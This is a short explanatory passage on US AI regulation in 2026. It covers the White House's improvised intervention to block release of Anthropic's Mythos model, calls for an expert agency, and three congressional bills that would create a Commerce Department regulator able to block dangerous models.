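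The White House had no specific authority to block the release of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, and no set threshold for doing so when it intervened, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, though that might have worsened its relations with the administration. Dean Ball, a former adviser to that administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, warned that the federal government was relying on laws written for other purposes and industries, and urged Congress to create an expert agency.

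Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. That month, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's bill is the most like a building code, since a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Under any of the three, a board could still be stricter than the regulator, but a company could no longer escape every outside check by replacing its directors.
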